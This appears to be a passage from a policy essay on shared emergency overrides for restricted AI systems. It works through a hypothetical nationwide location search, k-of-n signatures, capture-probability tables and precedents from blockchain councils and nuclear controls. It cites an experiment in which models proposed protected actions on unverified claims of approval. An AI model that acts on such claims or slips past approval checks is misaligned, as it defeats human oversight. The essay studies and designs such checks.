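The president's office reaches the duty judge forty minutes after the power fails. It has no evidence yet of a cyberattack and won't identify its source on the conspirators. Under a rule of prior approval, the judge could refuse the nationwide search and instead give investigators six hours to look for phones that were near the damaged substations just before the failure. Investigators could come back with more evidence or ask for warrants for particular people. If the attack was real, this might give conspirators elsewhere in the country time to escape. But the narrower search would expose far fewer people to an intrusion that might turn out to be unnecessary.

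At the sixth hour, the judge could renew the narrow search if the evidence had improved. In the tenth hour, when the power company traced the failure to a faulty transformer, the judge could end the search at once or let the access expire, without the president's office having to admit anything.

Under FISA's seven-day deadline, the office could finish the nationwide search four days before it had to apply for court approval. The act's standard would offer some protection, because an attorney general couldn't honestly claim probable cause to treat every resident as a foreign agent. But nobody outside the executive branch would review that claim until the office applied. A deadline of a few hours would suit an AI system better, and during those hours the software should withhold any results unrelated to the area around the substations.

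If a court could act only on a complaint, residents would first have to find out about the search. If an engineer told a newspaper on the second day, a judge might seal the results that evening, much as the Supreme Court froze employment terms at the steel mills, and forbid arrests based on them. At the pace of *Youngstown*, a final ruling would come 52 days after the search ended. The court could then order officials to delete the lists and pay damages to people they had wrongly arrested. It could enforce the deletion only if it knew where all the copies were, so the system should keep the results on servers that the court's engineer could inspect from the first hour.

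## Override shared among several parties

If one person holds the override, outsiders can pressure that person and accidents can cut them off. A president can threaten a judge, a lobbyist can lobby a chief executive, and a power cut can make either of them unreachable. Under k-of-n approval, an override takes effect only if at least k of n named holders approve it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, it takes any three of the five holders to lift a restriction.

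### Split keys and signed approvals

The simplest form of shared override is the two-person rule, which requires two people to act together, for example by turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach at once. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its security measures included two-party authorisation for access to model weights.

A group can also divide a cryptographic key among its members. Adi Shamir's 1979 method, known as secret sharing, encodes the key as a point on a curve. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A trusted machine picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the key, which is the value of y where x is zero. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a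 single point can have any value there. For a threshold of three, the machine uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and for a threshold of k it uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems replace each number with its remainder after division by a large prime.

A government could encrypt its phone-location records in this way and give shares of the key to five people. But whoever combines the shares then has the whole key, and could copy it and use it again after the 72 hours.

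Signed approvals avoid this problem. Each holder uses a private key to sign one exact request, and software outside the model checks and counts the signatures. *Governable AI* (2025) describes such a process for the rules that an AI system must obey. A signer plugs in a hardware key, and its chip signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the rules. The module that enforces the rules computes the hash of the file it receives and loads the file only if that hash matches the signed one. The process can require signatures from any M of N authorised people, as in a vote by a parliamentary majority.

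*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar scheme to human decisions about AI agents that have halted. The software counts each person once, however often they sign. The paper acknowledges that a holder with a valid key can still sign a malicious decision, and that the signature will pass the check. A signature proves who approved a request and that the AI didn't make up the approval, but not that the approval was justified.

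### Where the software should count

The model itself shouldn't count the approvals, because an official could simply type that three holders have agreed.

An experiment in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) suggests that models are unreliable here in both directions. In several conditions where nobody could have assembled a valid proof of approval for a false claim, Nvidia's Nemotron model still proposed the protected action 40 to 50 percent of the time. Claude made the opposite mistake under a two-of-three rule, using the approval in only 0.8 percent of the cases where the facts justified acting. The number of required signatures limited which proofs people could construct, but it didn't determine what the models tried to do. Checks in the programs a model has to call in order to act did constrain what happened.

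For the 72-hour search, the software that controls access to the phone records should therefore verify the signatures. It would then matter much less if someone had convinced the model that the search was authorised.

Requiring a threshold of signatures for an override cannot constrain a party that can run its own copy of the model without the signature check. But if the phone companies hold the records and release them only when enough override holders sign, a president's office with its own copy would have no records to search. This protection ends once somebody exports the records. It also doesn't prevent uses that need no special data, such as planning how to deploy troops in the capital.

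### The chance of capturing enough holders

Suppose an abuser has the same chance p of capturing each holder, and capturing one makes it no easier to capture another. The chance of capturing at least k of n holders is then

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n.

If each of five holders independently had a 10 percent chance of being captured (an invented figure), the chance of exactly three being captured would be 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. Adding the chances of four or five being captured gives about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single holder.

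The same formula gives the cost in missed emergencies. If each holder is unreachable 20 percent of the time, at least three of the five will be out of reach about 5.8 percent of the time, and a justified override will then fail however good the evidence is. A single holder would be unreachable 20 percent of the time, so the 3-of-5 rule does better on both counts. Other thresholds involve a harsher trade:

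| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuser captures enough holders | Chance that absences block a justified override |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

These figures hold only if the holders are independent, and they usually aren't. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a wallet at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, even though several people had to approve transfers from it. The thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, so each signer approved what looked like a routine transfer. The same trick could work on override holders if they all used one approval app or relied on one AI-written summary of the emergency.

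If there is also a 5 percent chance of a single event that captures all five holders, such as a hacked app or a wave of arrests, the total chance of capture becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 percent, nearly seven times what it was. Expanding to nine holders with a threshold of five lowers it only to 5.1 percent, although it would be 0.09 percent without the shared event. Halving the chance of the shared event helps more, lowering the figure for the original five holders to 3.3 percent. Independence therefore matters more than the number of holders, and a government choosing them should closely examine what they have in common.

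### Nuclear weapons

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch, but two people must act together to launch a missile. In a launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers check that the order is authentic and turn their keys together. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that opens only with a code from higher command. These measures can stop a rogue officer or a thief, but they don't require anyone to agree with the president. Similarly, a two-person rule for database administrators would stop one acting alone, but two conscientious administrators would still carry out an authenticated order for the nationwide search.

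There is little evidence of how such rules work when someone in the chain wants to fire. The best-known case is the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships were harassing with practice depth charges during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On the usual account, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Historians dispute the details, including whether the captain formally needed Arkhipov's consent, so the story is better evidence for having another senior person present than for any particular threshold.

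### The internet's root key

The internet's root key has a much fuller public record. Computers use it to verify answers from the top level of the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. PTI, an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, operates the key. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to insert their credentials to activate the hardware that contains the key. None of the officers may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The policy prints the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, so security evidently depends on the cards, the safes and the people present. Outsiders also hold seven shares of a recovery key, and any five can rebuild it.

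The holders usually meet four times a year, and IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the 61st meeting in April 2026. On October 11, the operators switched to a new root key on schedule, although ICANN received reports that this affected some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

In February 2020, staff had to postpone a key-signing ceremony after finding a fault in a mechanism protecting the safes, as IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported. A shared key can therefore be unavailable even when all its holders are willing to use it. The pandemic then stopped the holders from travelling to the April ceremony, so four of them sent their safe-deposit keys to staff who acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony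 in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the ICANN board approved the plan, that each set of credentials went to a different employee, and that anyone could watch the ceremony online. The staff also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

This seems to have been a sensible decision, and the outside holders followed the ceremony remotely. Still, the emergency led several independent people to give their credentials to employees of one organisation. A law on AI overrides should forbid such a handover, because a president who wanted to abuse the system could also cite an emergency to request one. Preparing signatures ahead of time is the better precedent. Holders could approve a few narrow emergency searches when there is no emergency, much as Congress could write exceptions into its approval of a system.

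The root key is also a poor model for an override that must work quickly. PTI has to be able to arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is fine for planned maintenance but far too slow for a power failure.

### Emergency councils on blockchains

Some blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers, come closer to the pace an AI override would need. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, people who own tokens in the Arbitrum blockchain vote on software changes, a process that normally takes at least 42 days. In a security emergency, nine of the 12 members of an elected Security Council can change the software immediately, but they must later publish a report justifying the change.

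The council used this power in April 2026. On April 18, attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a separate project, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. The council froze $71 million of the stolen funds after law enforcement helped identify the thief. Its announcement dates the freeze to the night of April 21, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared shortly after midnight on April 21, so the council probably acted late on April 20. That is about two days after the theft, which is quick for nine people in different organisations but would use up most of the 72-hour search.

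According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council added a function that let it send transactions in the thief's name, moved the money, and restored the original software, all in one step. Network users mostly approved of the result, but several asked what would stop the council from doing the same to somebody else, and one complained that there were no published criteria for when it could act. The constitution does limit emergency actions to a "true security emergency", and its example is a critical vulnerability in an Arbitrum chain. Whether a theft from another project qualifies is at least arguable. The nine signers acted honestly, but they effectively had access to any account, and only their judgement limited them to one.

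ZKsync, another blockchain, divides its emergency powers more finely. Its *Schedule 3* lets three of the eight Security Council members freeze the system for 12 hours, and six freeze it for seven days. Changing the software in an emergency takes six council members, five members of a separate body called the Guardians, and three signers from the ZKsync Foundation. An abuser would have to capture enough people in all three bodies to change the software, which is harder than capturing the same number from one body.

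ZKsync Guardians (2025) reported three emergency upgrades in their first year. One was a planned test, and the other two fixed technical faults. The Guardians reviewed 21 ordinary proposals and vetoed none. They attribute this partly to deterrence, which may be right, but inattentive Guardians would also have vetoed none. Two of the eight Guardians are co-founders of Matter Labs, the company that developed ZKsync, and Matter Labs also has a seat on the Security Council. It can't block an upgrade with those seats, but they make the three approvals less independent than they appear.

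### Germany's Joint Committee

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, divides a much larger emergency power between members of the federal parliament and the states. Since 1968 it has provided for a Joint Committee that can replace both chambers of parliament if the country is under attack and the Bundestag, the elected chamber, can't meet. The committee has 48 members. The Bundestag supplies 32 in proportion to party strength, and each of the 16 federal states supplies one. The members from the Bundestag can't belong to the government, and the states can't give their members instructions.

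The committee may take over only if two-thirds of those voting, and at least a majority of all its members, find that the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum. It can then pass laws but cannot amend the Basic Law. The two chambers can repeal its laws afterwards.

Germany has never used the committee, so nobody knows how it would perform, but two features of its design are still worth copying. The government must tell the committee about its plans for a state of defence, so members would already have some knowledge of them if an attack came. The committee also can't change the constitution, so its emergency laws can't become permanent by that route. The equivalent for an AI system would be to allow the override holders to open a database for a few hours but bar them from approving retraining that removes the warrant rule.

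### Proposals for AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. They worry about AI that is openly loyal to a country's leaders, AI with a secret loyalty, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest systems. They want developers to restrict even their own senior executives' access to models that lack safeguards, and to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

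A government that accepted the last recommendation would also have to share the release override, because a person who can lift the restrictions on every military system comes close to directing all of them. Sharing AI capabilities would help too, because a judge or an opposition politician needs good AI of their own to examine a technical request in an hour.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage that one disloyal model can do, but it also lets an office try another model when one refuses. The remedy is to make every supplier's model go through the same approval check before it can access sensitive records.

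Later proposals focus more on technical mechanisms. The signed rules in *Governable AI* and the signed decisions in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* could both enforce an approval threshold. However, the second paper lets whoever sets up the system decide on separation of duties and outside review, and those choices determine most of the protection.

### Who should sit, and who appoints them

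The office that asks for an override shouldn't also vote on it. If the president's office holds one of five seats under a 3-of-5 rule, it needs only two of the other four votes. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each of the other seats, its chance of success is 5.2 percent, compared with 0.9 percent if it held no seat. If the president also appoints a loyalist to another seat, the office needs only one more vote, and its chance rises to 27 percent. The requesting office should therefore present the evidence and leave the vote to others, much as the Romans separated the body that declared an emergency from the man who used the emergency powers.

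A judge and a member of the opposition are the strongest candidates. The judge is used to testing evidence and is hard to dismiss. The opposition member has the most reason to check whether a search is aimed at political targets. That member might also refuse a genuine request to embarrass the government, but under a 3-of-5 rule one refusal can't block it. A legislator from the governing party should probably be included too, because an override controlled only by the government's critics would have a weak claim to legitimacy.

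The case for giving the developer a vote is weaker, because it has no public mandate and stands to gain from government contracts. Its engineers can explain a technical request without the developer having a vote, so it seems better to make the developer an adviser that the other parties must consult. The exception is a developer that hosts the system, since it has a veto in practice anyway.

Foreign partners are the hardest candidates to assess. A president can't arrest a judge in an allied country, so a foreign holder would probably remain independent even if all the domestic holders were captured. However, few countries would let a foreigner vote on a search of their residents, and an ally has its own interests. A partner could instead keep a sealed copy of the logs, which would make the records hard to destroy but give the ally no say over the search.

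Several bodies should appoint the council's members. Arbitrum elects half of its council at a time, and its constitution advises against electing more than three people associated with one organisation. Nine of the 12 members must approve an action, so it takes four to block one, and no organisation that keeps to the guideline has a veto. Outside interests can also reshape a council. In April 2026, ZKsync token holders voted by 937 million tokens to about 15,500 to cut its Security Council from 12 members to eight, removing all the members who sat as individuals. According to the proposal from ZKsync Security Council (2026), ZKsync was developing more slowly, and potential customers, particularly banks, preferred organisations. Removing individuals may suit a payments network, but on a government's council, a private individual with no contracts to lose might be the most independent member.

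ZKsync's rules also let an emergency upgrade add or remove council members. For an AI system this would be dangerous, because people who captured the council once could use a single emergency approval to keep control of it. The release override should never be usable to change the list of holders or the threshold.

### Fewer approvals to stop than to release

It makes sense to require fewer approvals for stopping a system than for releasing it, because people notice a mistaken stop and can usually undo it. Lack of authority was also a common obstacle to stopping harmful systems in the incidents Perez studied. But a single approval may be too few. In the table above, if any one of five holders could shut everything down, an abuser would have a 41 percent chance of finding one willing to do it, and the shutdown could harm hospitals that rely on the system. Requiring two approvals reduces that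 chance to 8.1 percent, while absences would block a necessary stop less than 1 percent of the time.

The number of approvals required could also rise with the scope and length of the stop. A single holder could safely suspend one search for a few hours, since the worst result is a delay. Halting the whole system could take two approvals, and keeping it off for more than a day could take three. ZKsync's 12-hour and seven-day freezes follow this pattern. ZKsync also guards against repeated freezes by a small group. Once its council has used both kinds of freeze, it can't begin another until an emergency upgrade has passed.

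Designers can't always tell from a request's name whether it is a stop or a release. Arbitrum's council stopped a thief from spending stolen money by giving itself the ability to move money without the owner's consent. If requests labelled as freezes had needed only three approvals, three people could have used this very broad power. The number of approvals required should depend on what the request changes in the software.

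### Deadlock and blurred responsibility

If the holders disagree, the restriction stays in place by default, and investigators can still ask for ordinary warrants.

Absence is easier to fix than disagreement, but adding deputies can make abuse easier. If every holder has a deputy who is also unreachable 20 percent of the time, independently of the holder, the chance that absences block a 3-of-5 override falls from 5.8 percent to about 0.06 percent. But if either can sign at any time, an abuser has two people to try for each seat, and the chance of capture rises from 0.9 percent to about 5.1 percent. That loses nearly half the protection gained by sharing the override rather than giving it to a single holder. The software should therefore accept a deputy's signature only after the holder has failed to answer several calls. Requiring holders to respond quickly also helps. ZKsync's council members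 have six hours, which is too long for the first night of an attack. People on a paid rota could probably respond within half an hour.

Sharing a decision can also make each person less careful. In August 2007, the crew of an American B-52 bomber unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing from storage. Several groups of airmen should have checked the missiles, but apparently each relied on another group to have done it. Five override holders could do the same, especially if the first to sign is a respected judge.

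One remedy is to hide the votes until every available holder has voted. Another is to have each holder write down what they checked, in their own words, and to publish the reasons when it is safe. A joint report like the one Arbitrum requires is less useful for this because nine people can sign a justification that none of them would have defended alone, though the signatures do prevent a holder from denying the vote later.

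### Five holders on the night of the power failure

Suppose a country gives its override to a judge, a legislator from each of the two main parties, an inspector appointed by the legislature, and a representative of the regional governments. Any three of them can approve a release of location records, and the phone companies' software opens the records only when it has their signatures.

When the power fails, the inspector and the regional representative are in the regions without electricity, and neither they nor their deputies answer, so the president's office needs all three remaining holders to approve. When it asks for the nationwide search, the legislator from the president's party approves, but the judge and the opposition legislator refuse because the office can't show that an attack took place. An hour later, all three sign a request for a six-hour search for phones that were near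 the damaged substations. A 4-of-5 rule would have made even this search impossible.

The office then announces that the opposition legislator is one of the conspirators, and the police arrest her. Her seat stays empty and the threshold stays at three, so the office now needs three of the other four holders, which makes approval harder to get. A rule that counted only the holders still in office might have lowered the threshold. The office could still run its own copy of the model, but it would need another source of phone records.

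In the ninth hour, the inspector gets through on a satellite phone. The judge and the governing party's legislator have agreed to renew the narrow search, and it resumes once the inspector signs. An hour later, the power company reports a faulty transformer. The inspector suspends the search, which he can do alone for twelve hours, and nobody signs to restart it.
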